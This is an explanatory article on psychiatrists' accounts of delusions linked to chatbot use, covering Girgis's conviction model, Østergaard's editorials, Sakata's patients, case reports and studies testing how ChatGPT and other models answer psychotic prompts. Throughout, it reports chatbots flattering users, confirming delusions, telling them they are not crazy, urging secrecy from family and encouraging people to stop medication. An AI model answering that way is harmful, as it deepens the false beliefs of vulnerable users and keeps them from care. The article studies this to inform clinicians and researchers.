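# Ragy Girgis and other psychiatrists on delusions linked to chatbots

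## The psychiatrists, the 2023 prediction and the first reported cases

Chatbot-related delusions are false beliefs that arise or grow worse alongside heavy use of chatbots, above all OpenAI's ChatGPT. Journalists began to report them widely in spring 2025, often calling them "AI psychosis", which is not a clinical diagnosis. In a typical report, someone turns to a chatbot for ordinary help, then moves on to mysticism, conspiracy or a great discovery. After weeks of long exchanges, they hold a belief that family and friends cannot talk them out of. Psychiatrists who have looked at such cases mostly accept that the chatbot played some part. They disagree about how large that part was, whether healthy people are at risk, how well patients recover and what to call the condition.

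Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University in New York, believes that chatbots rarely cause a delusion but can strengthen an unusual idea that a vulnerable person already has. Søren Dinesen Østergaard of Aarhus University in Denmark raised the possibility of chatbot-linked delusions in 2023, before anyone had verified a case. Keith Sakata treated some of the first American patients with such delusions at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). His colleagues Joseph Pierre and Karthik Sarma helped write probably the first clinical description of a case, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. Hamilton Morrin of King's College London led an early review of press reports about these cases.

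### Psychosis, delusions and sycophancy

In the National Academy of Medicine interview *What is AI Psychosis?*, Girgis defines psychosis as having at least one of four symptoms: delusions, hallucinations, disorganized speech and disorganized behaviour. Hallucinations are perceptions of things that are not there, such as a voice in an empty room. Psychosis is a state rather than a single illness. Schizophrenia produces it, and bipolar disorder and delusional disorder can too.

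A delusion is a false belief that a person holds with full conviction and keeps despite contrary evidence. Plenty of people hold fringe opinions that are wrong or very odd but not delusional, and psychiatrists spend years learning to tell the difference. It depends largely on whether the person has any doubt. A man who suspects that his neighbours are spying on him, but admits when pressed that he may be mistaken, has at most an attenuated delusion, which is an unusual idea held with less than full conviction. Girgis expresses conviction as a percentage and reserves the word "delusion" for 100%. He thinks that most people have a few unusual ideas that they hold with less conviction than that.

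Attenuated delusions matter to psychiatrists because they can precede a psychotic disorder. This period of milder symptoms is called prodromal psychosis, or clinical high risk. The Medscape article *AI Psychosis* (2025) cites a Yale University study that put the average time from the first changes to a full psychotic episode at about 22 months. During that time, a person may still have some capacity for reality testing, the ability to check an idea against the outside world and correct it.

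Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise and validate its user. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) describe it as validation without reality testing, which is why it worries psychiatrists more than ordinary flattery would. It comes at least partly from training, because developers adjust their models according to how users rate the answers, and users like answers that agree with them.

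### Girgis and the study of early psychosis

Girgis completed his psychiatric residency and a three-year fellowship at Columbia, then joined the faculty. He is now professor of clinical psychiatry there and at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. He uses brain imaging and clinical trials to study schizophrenia, especially its early stages. Much of his research concerns people in the prodromal period, before full psychosis. He wants to identify what predicts which of them will develop it, so that clinicians can intervene while patients still have some doubt about their delusional beliefs.

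He also knows such people from a Columbia clinic for patients who have early psychosis or may be developing it. He told the National Academy of Medicine that some years ago, patients there often reported that articles and videos they found online were reinforcing their unusual ideas. So when journalists began to ask him about chatbots, he recognized the pattern. He says many of the specialists who comment on the subject work in his area of psychiatry, because "understanding conviction and attenuated psychotic symptoms is what we do".

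His first widely read comments appeared in June 2025, in Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions*. The article relied on accounts from relatives and friends of ChatGPT users, some of whom supplied screenshots. One woman's husband had turned to ChatGPT for help with a screenplay, and within weeks he believed that he and the AI were meant to save the planet from climate disaster. Another man read in a ChatGPT exchange that the FBI was targeting him, that he could access secret CIA files with his mind, and that he was "not crazy". The replies also steered him away from mental health care.

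Girgis read what ChatGPT had written to users and judged it as he would judge a clinician's conduct. "You do not feed into their ideas," he told Futurism. "That is wrong." He compared the chatbot's influence to peer pressure and said that it could "fan the flames", or be what clinicians call "the wind of the psychotic fire". He was speaking of people already in a vulnerable state, whom a chatbot might push further. The worst thing he could imagine was a chatbot advising a psychiatric patient to stop taking medication. Futurism reported such a case, in which a woman whose schizophrenia had been under control for years stopped taking her medication after, according to her sister, ChatGPT told her that she was not schizophrenic.

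Transcripts show what the program wrote, and a psychiatrist can tell from them that it was a bad way to answer a psychotic person. They are much weaker evidence of how ill the user was before the first message, and Girgis had not examined the people concerned. *The Rise of “AI Psychosis”*, a later article for clinicians that he co-wrote with Jutla, Onwuzulike and others, warns that a user with no recorded psychiatric history may still have had a vulnerability that nobody had recognized or reported, and that media reports alone cannot establish a causal link.

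### Østergaard's editorial of August 2023

The review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes how people with psychosis have woven the technology of their day into their delusions for more than a century. Østergaard, who heads a research unit on affective disorders at Aarhus University Hospital, had a more specific worry. After trying out ChatGPT and similar programs, he had what he later called a "gut feeling" that they could be risky for people prone to delusions, as reported in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2023 he set out the idea in an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, using the title to ask whether generative AI chatbots would generate delusions in individuals prone to psychosis.

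Østergaard gave two main reasons for thinking that they might. The first was that the exchange feels real. A user can easily feel that a human is writing the replies while knowing that this is not so. He thought it likely that this "cognitive dissonance", the strain of holding two conflicting ideas, could feed delusions in people already prone to psychosis. The second was that a chatbot's inner workings are obscure. Even a user who fully accepts that a machine is writing the replies may wonder how it can answer so well, which leaves plenty of room for speculation and paranoia.

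Østergaard then gave examples of such delusions in the words of imaginary patients. One believes that a foreign intelligence agency is using the chatbot to spy on him. Another believes that the chatbot's choice of words contains a message meant only for her, which psychiatrists call a delusion of reference. She regrets that she may not reveal the message. A third, after staying up all night with the chatbot, has just emailed Al Gore a plan for cutting carbon emissions that the patient believes will save the planet.

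All of this was hypothesis in 2023, when there were no verified cases. Østergaard advised clinicians to get to know the technology so that they could recognize such symptoms if they saw them.

Later accounts have credited the editorial with more than it contains. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, a news article on Østergaard's prediction, says the 2023 argument applies especially when a chatbot "obligingly confirms far‑fetched ideas". Østergaard did not include this tendency, known as sycophancy, among his reasons until two years later. Some accounts also trace the term "AI psychosis" to the editorial, but its title and examples are about delusions, which are only one of the four symptoms that can mark psychosis.

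The first point affects how much credit the prediction deserves. Østergaard predicted the kind of belief that would appear, sometimes closely, as with the husband with the screenplay, who resembles the Al Gore example. His explanation fits the cases less well. Few of the people in the 2025 reports seem to have been troubled that a machine could write like a person. The chatbots were telling most of them that they were right. The argument from opacity has held up better, since a number of users did develop delusions that the chatbot itself was a hidden being or a higher power.

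### The reports of 2025 and the second editorial

In spring 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because it had made the chatbot, in the company's words, "overly flattering or agreeable". News stories about delusional users were becoming more common at about the same time. *Rolling Stone* described people whose partners had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor or believed that they had brought it to life. *The New York Times* reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about the theory that the world is a simulation. According to Dolan's summary, ChatGPT's replies described Torres as one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others from within. They encouraged him to give up his medication and promised that he could fly if he believed it completely. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking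 to ChatGPT before he realized that something was wrong.

Jutla and colleagues, drawing on press reports, describe the case of Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old in Florida diagnosed with schizophrenia. He fell in love with a ChatGPT persona he called Juliet, became convinced that OpenAI had killed her, and talked of violent revenge. ChatGPT's replies encouraged him. He did not recover from his delusion and died in a "suicide by police", in which a person provokes officers into using lethal force.

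Monthly views of the 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. By then, Østergaard had been receiving emails from chatbot users, journalists and especially worried relatives, who described long sessions in which an unusual idea had grown into a firm false belief. He responded with a second editorial, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions: From Guesswork to Emerging Cases* (Østergaard, 2025). *Acta Psychiatrica Scandinavica* received the three-page editorial on 24 July 2025, accepted it two days later and published it in its October issue.

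Østergaard now focused on sycophancy. He argued that because training rewards answers that please users, a chatbot may repeat a person's beliefs back with approval even when they are delusional, and that someone who is becoming psychotic needs the opposite. "Personally, I'm quite certain that there is a causal relationship," he told Aarhus University, adding that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody had tested the hypothesis.

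He proposed three lines of research. Clinicians should publish case reports, with the patient's consent, so that the field would no longer depend on newspaper stories. Researchers should interview patients at length about their experience. They should also run experiments in which volunteers talk to chatbots, some made more agreeable than others, while the researchers measure the volunteers' thoughts, mood and brain activity. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, his group has since searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found several cases of apparent harm.

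The press cases showed why clinical reports were needed. Morrin and colleagues collected seventeen media reports in mid-2025 and looked for common themes. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), they conceded that nobody could tell which of the people described already had risk factors for psychotic illness. Even an accurate account from a relative may leave out the person's earlier history.

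### Keith Sakata's patients

Unlike the newspapers, Sakata had treated the people he described. In August 2025, while a psychiatry resident at UCSF, he wrote in a thread on X that he had seen a dozen people hospitalized after "losing touch with reality because of AI". Harrison Dupré's *Research Psychiatrist Warns He’s Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis* brought the thread to a wider audience. By December the count was 12 hospital patients and three in an outpatient clinic, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Slashdot's *AI Chatbots May Be Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* summarizes.

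In the thread, Sakata named sleep loss, drugs and mood episodes as other factors and called AI "the trigger" but "not the gun", although the opening sounds like a claim that AI made these people ill. In remarks that Medscape quotes in *AI Psychosis*, he said that some of the patients had recently lost a job, some had used alcohol or stimulants, and some had an underlying vulnerability such as a mood disorder. Stress, poor sleep and isolation were common in the days before symptoms got worse. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Health Journalism Glossary* describes the patients as young and middle-aged adults, also mentions their isolation, and quotes Sakata's view that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities".

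The patients had all used chatbots for long, absorbed stretches, exchanging hundreds of messages. One conversation began as an ordinary discussion of quantum mechanics and turned into something close to religion. Sakata drew on accounts from families, roommates and outpatient clinicians as well as from the patients themselves. In several cases, symptoms seemed to intensify over only a few days of sustained chatbot use. That is far shorter than the 22 months in the Yale study, but the Yale figure runs from the earliest changes to the full episode, while Sakata was describing a worsening that may have come at the end of a much longer decline. Drugs and lost sleep can also bring on psychosis quickly.

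"The technology might not introduce the delusion," Sakata told the *Journal*, as quoted in the AI Incident Database. He said the person presents the delusion as reality, and the computer accepts it and "reflects it back". He did not claim that a chatbot alone had made any of the twelve psychotic. A dozen patients in one city could not show how common such cases are. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center later reviewed the records of 215,712 mental health patients and found such cases rare overall, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

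News reports often described Sakata's patients as having "AI-induced psychosis". In an interview for Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse*, he called it "A.I.-aided psychosis", which is much closer to Girgis's analogy of wind and fire. But he considered more people to be at risk than Girgis did, writing in his thread that the "uncomfortable truth" is that "we're all vulnerable".

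## How a chatbot strengthens a belief

Girgis told the National Academy of Medicine that a chatbot can push a person's conviction in an unusual idea closer to 100%.

Suppose a man has begun to wonder whether he has a special part in saving the world. The thought excites him, but he mostly doubts it, and his conviction is about 20%. A friend would probably laugh or look concerned. He tells a chatbot instead, and it responds seriously and compliments him on his mission. Girgis gives a similar example, in which a user who claims to be the Messiah gets an answer amounting to "you're an extremely special person". The man's conviction rises to 30%. He still has many doubts and his family would notice no change, but he is more likely to bring the subject up again.

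Jutla and colleagues, who include Girgis, explain why a chatbot's replies so often agree with the user. A language model produces a likely continuation of the text it is given, which includes whatever the user has just asserted. Common delusional ideas also appear in the model's training data. The reply can therefore restate the user's idea in more detail, or more persuasively, than the user did.

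They describe the case of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto who came to believe he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Brooks tried to test his idea by repeatedly asking ChatGPT, the source of the error, whether the formula was real, and its replies assured him more than fifty times that it was. When he asked whether the program was just hyping him up, the answer began "Not at all".

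Girgis says a person's conviction might rise from 1% to 2%, 20% to 30%, 65% to 67% or 99% to 100%. He considers the last of these the worst, because someone who is 99% convinced still has "an iota of doubt" that a doctor or relative can work with. Once conviction reaches 100%, he regards the delusion as irreversible.

Clinicians in his field score such symptoms from 0 to 6. Ordinary people typically score 1 or 2. Scores of 3 to 5 mean the idea is attenuated, and 6 means it is fully delusional. Girgis does not say how the percentages convert into scores, except that 100% conviction is a 6. The man in the example might go from 20% to 30% and keep the same score. The percentages help explain Girgis's point, but he did not get them by measuring chatbot users.

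### Two types of case, and who is vulnerable

Girgis distinguishes this kind of reinforcement from cases in which someone who already has a psychotic disorder talks to a chatbot, is persuaded to stop taking medication and relapses. He thinks these medication cases are probably more common, although the press covers them less. He offers no figures. They also need a different explanation, because a patient can relapse after stopping an antipsychotic even if the chatbot never endorsed a delusional idea. Girgis groups some suicides with reinforced delusions because he thinks the chatbot strengthens a suicidal thought in the same way.

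He thinks reinforcement generally does serious harm only to people who are already vulnerable. Some might be 60% convinced of an idea before the first message. Others have a personality that makes them easier to sway, and he lists mood instability, difficulty tolerating anxiety, poor reality testing and identity diffusion, which is an unstable sense of who one is. Jutla and colleagues add poor attention, high neuroticism and a reliance on defences such as projection, in which people attribute their own feelings to others. They argue partly by analogy that, since these traits may draw people to fringe ideologies, they may also make people susceptible to chatbots. These are plausible risk factors for a clinician to keep in mind, but the list does not come from a study comparing chatbot users who became delusional with users who did not.

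### Chatbots and internet rabbit holes

Girgis calls the phenomenon "quantitatively new" but "qualitatively" very similar to what the internet has been doing for decades. People with an unusual idea have long searched for it online and found pages that agreed with them. Social media made this easier because algorithms showed them more of what interested them. A chatbot has a stronger effect, he says, because it answers quickly and much as a human would, and people absorb information more readily from a human than from an article. He said in Columbia Magazine's *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here’s Why* (2026) that personalized feedback probably adds to the effect.

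Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, see chatbots as more of a break with the past. They point out that a user and a chatbot create the content together, whereas people only consume a web page. This is a fair objection to Girgis. A man who searches the web for evidence that he lives in a simulation will find only what other people have written about simulations, but a chatbot can tell him what last night's dream means for his own place in one. The comparison with rabbit holes therefore fits a chatbot that only agrees with the user better than one that adds ideas of its own.

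### Other accounts of the mechanism

Østergaard's explanation of how delusions grow is close to Girgis's, except that he puts more weight on sycophancy.

Østergaard has since proposed that chatbots can worsen mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy, in a way that depends less on false beliefs. The chatbot matches the person's elated mood, keeps pace with racing thoughts, may encourage sexual impulsiveness and is available all night to someone who badly needs sleep. He compares this to the way people catch emotions from each other.

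He tested the idea by opening a free ChatGPT account and pretending to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised his energy and followed him from topic to topic. It drafted a flirtatious text message to a waitress he had supposedly met at a family dinner, and a pitch for a cryptocurrency whose value would depend on the movements of the planets. When he revealed what he was doing, it produced a good summary of the dangers. He admits that this was one conversation, that he wanted to prove a point and that he may have steered the program toward these replies.

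Morrin and colleagues are more interested in how people get to that stage. Sapatkin (2025) summarizes the path they found in some of their seventeen cases from press reports in *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*. A person starts by using a chatbot for everyday tasks and comes to trust it. Later their questions become personal, emotional or philosophical. The chatbot's agreeable replies then amplify whichever theme interests them, so they spend more time on it and get more such replies. Morrin and colleagues call this a "slippery slope". Eventually the person's reality testing fails, and they become "epistemically unmoored" from what other people accept as real.

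They also suggest that a sudden delusional statement might trigger a warning from a chatbot's safeguards, but a delusion that develops over hundreds of messages may not, because each message is only slightly odder than the one before. In Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, Morrin described the result as "a sort of echo chamber for one".

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, think the chatbot's side of the conversation changes as well, and call the process "bidirectional belief amplification". A paranoid message makes a paranoid reply more likely, because the model adapts to what is already in the conversation. The reply makes the user more paranoid, and the user's next message shifts the model further. Human biases strengthen the loop, because people favour information that supports what they already think, and people with psychosis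 tend to reach confident conclusions on little evidence.

Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop with 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and another played the chatbot. Every conversation began with the user worrying that coworkers had deliberately left them out of a team lunch. The simulated users varied in how paranoid they were at the start, and the chatbots had one of six styles, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy of the model rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Paranoia in a chatbot message predicted paranoia in the next user message (a coefficient of 0.374), and the effect in the other direction was slightly larger (0.450). The simulation is decent evidence about how GPT-4o-mini responds to paranoid text but, as Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge, hardly evidence about people, because no people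 took part.

### The argument over "folie à deux"

The title of their paper refers to folie à deux, a psychiatric term for two people who share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. Jutla and colleagues accept that the comparison captures how a delusion can grow in conversation, but they object that a true folie à deux needs two individuals and a chatbot is a statistical model. They see treating it as an individual as part of the danger. They prefer a comparison to Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection.

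*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) raises a more technical objection. In the classic account, a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone close who is not psychotic. Under that account, a chatbot that passed on a delusion would have to be psychotic, which makes no sense.

Dohnány and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They say that when they apply words like "belief" and "delusion" to a chatbot, they mean its capacity to play a character who has beliefs. They also offer the description "single-person echo chamber", which Jutla and colleagues think may be clearer. The two groups therefore disagree less about what a chatbot is than the exchange suggests. The Narcissus metaphor conveys the user's loneliness but leaves out the new material a chatbot adds. Narcissus's pool showed him only himself, whereas Jutla and colleagues themselves say that chatbots elaborate on what users tell them.

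### Where the accounts make different predictions

These accounts are mostly compatible. Sycophancy could explain why a chatbot agrees, Morrin's path could explain how the user came to trust it, and Girgis's percentages could describe what happens to the user's belief. The accounts differ in what they predict about a patient's chat history.

If Girgis is right, the unusual idea should usually come from the user, and the chatbot's replies should strengthen it. Morrin's and Dohnány's accounts leave more room for a belief that forms during the conversation, with the user and the chatbot each contributing parts of it. The journalist Rachel Sim reports that the title of Morrin's review, as published in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, includes the phrase "delusion co-creation". Dohnány's loop also implies that the replies should get worse as a conversation goes on, which Girgis's account does not require.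 On his account, a chatbot that was equally agreeable throughout could still push someone from 20% to 100%.

If Østergaard's hypothesis about mania is right, a chatbot could correct every false statement and still harm an elated person by keeping them talking until four in the morning.

Girgis and Østergaard both consider human-like design important, but its role is still an open question. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people shifted their answers to general-knowledge questions more when they saw the chatbot as intelligent, while seeing it as conscious was a weaker predictor. Answering such questions is very different from forming a delusion, but if the result carries over, reminding users that they are talking to a machine may help less than Girgis hopes, because people can trust a machine precisely for being clever and impartial.

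*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) comes closest to testing the two-way account on real people. It analyzes the chat logs of 19 users who had fairly severe delusional episodes and finds that false beliefs grew through mutual influence between user and chatbot. All 19 had submitted their transcripts to a study of chatbot harms, so they cannot represent users in general. The analysis relies on the order of messages, which is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would provide, but an experiment would mean trying to make people delusional.

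### The Columbia test of ChatGPT

In Girgis's account, the process begins when a chatbot's reply mirrors an unusual idea. This step is easy to test without putting anyone at risk, and Shen, Hamati, Girgis, Jutla and two colleagues did so in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They wrote 79 statements that a person with psychosis might type into ChatGPT, based on the symptoms covered by a standard interview for psychosis risk: 16 statements showed unusual or delusional ideas, 17 suspicion or persecution, 15 grandiosity, 15 hallucinations or similar disturbances, and 16 disorganized communication. For each one, they wrote a control statement of similar length, structure and content without the psychotic element.

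On 28 and 29 August 2025 the researchers gave all 158 prompts to three versions of ChatGPT: the free product, the older paid model GPT-4o and the newer paid default, GPT-5 Auto. This produced 474 replies. Two clinicians scored each reply without knowing which version it came from. They gave it 0 if it was completely appropriate, 1 if somewhat appropriate and 2 if completely inappropriate. When their scores differed by one point, the researchers used the more lenient one. The clinicians saw the prompts, so they could tell a psychotic statement from a control.

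All three versions did much worse on the psychotic prompts. Shen and colleagues analysed each version separately and found odds ratios of about 43 for the free product, 14 for GPT-4o and 9 for GPT-5 Auto. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 18 to 113 for the free product.

An odds ratio of 43 means that the odds of a bad reply were 43 times as high, not that a bad reply was 43 times as likely. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose that 2% of replies to control prompts and 50% of replies to psychotic prompts were poor. A poor reply would be 25 times as likely after a psychotic prompt, but the odds ratio would be 49, because the odds would be 50 to 50 after a psychotic prompt and 2 to 98 after a control prompt. The two measures are nearly the same for rare events and diverge when an event is common, as it is here.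 NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* notes that clinicians rated most control replies completely appropriate, while Columbia Magazine reports that chatbots in the team's tests respond appropriately to delusional prompts only about half the time. Because the study used three grades, its odds ratios refer to the odds of getting a worse grade, which need not be the worst one.

Press coverage gives two different figures for the free version. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) gives 43, while Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, gives 26. Both figures are based on the same replies. The 26 comes from the study's main analysis, which compared all three versions in one statistical model, and the 43 comes from an analysis of the free version alone. The joint model's estimate is probably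 lower because some of its terms have to fit all the data at once. The "times more likely" wording appears in the preprint's own summary, so journalists are not solely to blame for it.

In the joint analysis, GPT-5 Auto did better than the free product. Jutla told Dolan that GPT-4o and GPT-5 did not differ statistically, even though OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as safer. He pointed out that ChatGPT has about 900 million users and only 50 million subscribers, so most users have the version that did worst.

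In an exploratory analysis, grandiose and disorganized prompts drew inappropriate replies more often than delusional ones did. Grandiosity is a common feature of mania, so this fits Østergaard's concern about elated users. It is also consistent with how chatbots work. Grandiose plans look like ambition. In one of the team's test prompts, the user claimed that a "cosmic council" had appointed them to guide humanity, and ChatGPT replied with a to-do list. Morrin and colleagues had already suggested that when a user's language is disorganized, a chatbot will assume a sensible meaning and carry on rather than ask what the user meant.

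The study supports the first step in Girgis's account but doesn't test the next one, because it measured chatbots' replies and did not track anyone's conviction. Each prompt was also sent in a new session, whereas the reported delusions developed over long conversations. Jutla thinks the results may therefore understate the problem. The models date from August 2025, and OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared. The Columbia team has since tested several versions of Google's Gemini. According to Columbia Magazine, all of them performed poorly, and the free versions of both companies' chatbots failed most often.

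### Long conversations and newer models

Nicholls and colleagues, including Morrin, studied how a long conversation affects a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a conversation with an early version of GPT-5. Over 116 turns, Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation he could edit, and the chatbot took the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. In December 2025, the researchers gave five models a set of worrying messages from Lee, with none of this conversation, its first 50 turns or all of it as context. Human raters scored the replies for risk and safety from 0 to 3.

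GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast had average risk scores between 1.5 and 1.9, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Instant scored below 0.3. GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with all of it. Gemini's rose almost as steeply, and Grok's was high from the start. GPT-5.2 and Claude had higher safety scores with more history, because their replies used Lee's earlier messages as evidence that he was unwell. Jutla's expectation that long conversations make things worse was right for only some of the models.

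The study also scored agreement separately from flattery, and the two did not go together. Some of the most harmful replies contained no praise but took the simulation for granted and continued from there. This refines Østergaard's explanation, since a developer could make a chatbot much less flattering and leave the dangerous agreement in place. The raters also distinguished accepting Lee's beliefs from adding to them. GPT-4o mostly accepted them, while Grok and Gemini added a good deal. When Lee decided that he was the only real person, Gemini replied that other people were not "currently being rendered at full consciousness resolution" for him. Girgis's model, in which a chatbot raises conviction in an existing idea, fits GPT-4o better than Grok or Gemini.

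When Lee said he wanted to stop his mood stabilizers, every model recommended talking to the prescriber first. But when GPT-4o had the full history, it also accepted that the drugs were dulling his perception of the simulation and suggested that he keep a log of what he perceived without them.

Nicholls and colleagues generated only one reply for nearly every combination of model, message and history, and the whole history followed a single invented patient, Lee. They could not know whether a real patient like Lee would have listened to the safer replies or looked for a more agreeable chatbot.

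Other tests have had mixed results on whether newer models are better. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found less sycophancy and less reinforcement of delusions in ChatGPT-5 than in ChatGPT-4o over many turns, a difference that the Columbia team did not see with single prompts. The paper still found substantial levels of bad behaviour in the updated models. *DelusionEval* (2026) used 677 conversation histories built from transcripts and found no steady improvement in models that were newer, larger or able to reason before answering. Several behaviours associated with delusional spirals became more frequent as conversations got longer.

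## Whether chatbots can make a healthy person psychotic, and whether patients recover

Girgis accepts that a chatbot can push someone who has never been psychotic into a first episode. In ReachMD's *Digital Danger*, an interview for clinicians, he described people with some unusual ideas but no psychotic disorder, whom a chatbot makes more convinced of those ideas until they develop a disorder. But he doubts that such people were healthy to begin with. His team told Columbia Magazine in July 2026 that they had no reason to think chatbot use alone could cause psychosis. They suspected that the people in the reported cases had already been close to serious mental illness.

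Genetics makes this plausible. Girgis told the National Academy of Medicine that about 1% of people develop schizophrenia, but the risk is about 5% for someone with an affected sibling, 9% with an affected parent and 45% with an affected twin. Some people carry new mutations that neither parent has, and severe stress around birth, such as from a famine, also raises the risk. A person can therefore be vulnerable without a family history or earlier symptoms. But more than half of people whose twin has schizophrenia never develop it, so vulnerability is not enough by itself. Later experience, perhaps including chatbot use, may determine who becomes ill.

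Karthik Sarma thinks chatbot use may sometimes be a result of psychosis. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes a lot of showers when manic. The showers are an early sign of the mania, not a cause. Similarly, people who are becoming psychotic may use chatbots more and talk to them about their delusions. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might worsen an episode that was coming anyway, or make it start sooner. He considers it unlikely that a chatbot could trigger psychosis in someone with no risk factors, but adds that "we don't know for sure".

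Some cases must also be coincidence. Columbia Magazine reports that more than a million people a year develop schizophrenia or a related disorder. ChatGPT has about 900 million users, roughly a ninth of the world's population. If they are as prone to psychosis as everyone else, about 100,000 of them would become ill every year even if ChatGPT had no effect. So a newly psychotic person's use of a chatbot is very weak evidence that the chatbot caused the psychosis.

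In 2025, Østergaard was "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions, but he wanted evidence, starting with case reports from clinicians. Several have since appeared, including one of his own.

### Two patients with different histories

Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, describe a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and understood well how language models work. She took an antidepressant and a stimulant for depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but she had never been psychotic or manic. After losing 36 hours of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

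ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces he had left online and told her "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became more convinced over another sleepless night, it told her she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganized, believing that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her.

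Her delusions cleared on an antipsychotic, and she went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she again believed that she was in touch with her brother and went back to hospital for three days. By then ChatGPT was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

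Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, which supports the possibility that its role was coincidental. But they conclude from the chat logs that it helped the first set form. Lost sleep and a prescribed stimulant are better candidates for a common cause, because they preceded both episodes while a chatbot's encouragement clearly preceded only one. However, the first episode may itself have made the second more likely.

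The other patient, a Danish man in his twenties, is harder to explain in this way. Østergaard and the psychiatrist who had treated him published a preprint about his case in August 2026. As far as they knew, neither he nor any of his relatives had ever been mentally ill. He took no medication, used no drugs and drank little. He had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. But he was under strain. He was finishing his master's thesis, both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses, another close relative was dying, and a foot injury kept him from exercising.

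About three months before his admission, he uploaded around 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment. He felt that it knew him, and he began to use it much more. Over about four weeks, he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement called "the Herd", and that it could protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025 by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT's replies endorsed these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to hide them from people who did not understand him. He spent two days roaming the grounds of the Danish parliament until the security service asked him to leave. On the day his family took him to hospital, he had been contacting prominent politicians, as Østergaard's imaginary patient of 2023 had emailed Al Gore.

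Drugs, medication and known earlier illness cannot explain this episode. Lost sleep probably cannot either, because his smartwatch showed about eight hours a night, although his family thought he slept less on the trip when they first noticed a change in him. That trip was eight weeks before his admission, and his heavy chatbot use seems to have begun about a month before it, which also counts against Sarma's comparison with the showers. But giving a chatbot 200 pages of a diary could itself have been an early sign of mania.

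The patient is sure that he would not have become ill without ChatGPT. Østergaard and his co-author "fully agree", while acknowledging that they cannot know what would have happened otherwise. The patient had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but his doctors did not pursue it. About six months after leaving hospital, he read a newspaper article about chatbot-related delusions and contacted the journalist. This is a reason for some caution, because the article may have influenced his explanation, though it cannot have influenced the chat log, which his psychiatrist read in full.

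A full history can change how such a case looks. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who also had no psychiatric history. ChatGPT congratulated him on completing "Level 1 of Enlightenment", but his symptoms followed a large amount of psilocybin, taken with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and he had slept about five hours in six nights. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the likelier cause. A journalist with only the transcript could easily have presented him as a healthy man made psychotic by ChatGPT.

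Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, report on a 30-year-old software developer who had no psychiatric history and did not misuse drugs. She turned to a chatbot for emotional support and eventually used it for several hours a day. The replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from her husband that she decided he was secretly writing them. This case fits Østergaard's original 2023 argument unusually well, because her delusion grew out of the feeling that a human was behind the text. She was also chronically short of sleep, unhappy in her marriage and looking after a child who was often ill. Treuer and Incze say they cannot establish what caused her psychosis, and that people who are becoming psychotic may seek out a chatbot's company.

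### The problem with hidden vulnerability

Girgis and his co-authors can say the Danish man may have had a vulnerability nobody detected, which is a reasonable suspicion about any one patient. But if the only evidence for the vulnerability is that the person later became psychotic, no patient could count against the theory.

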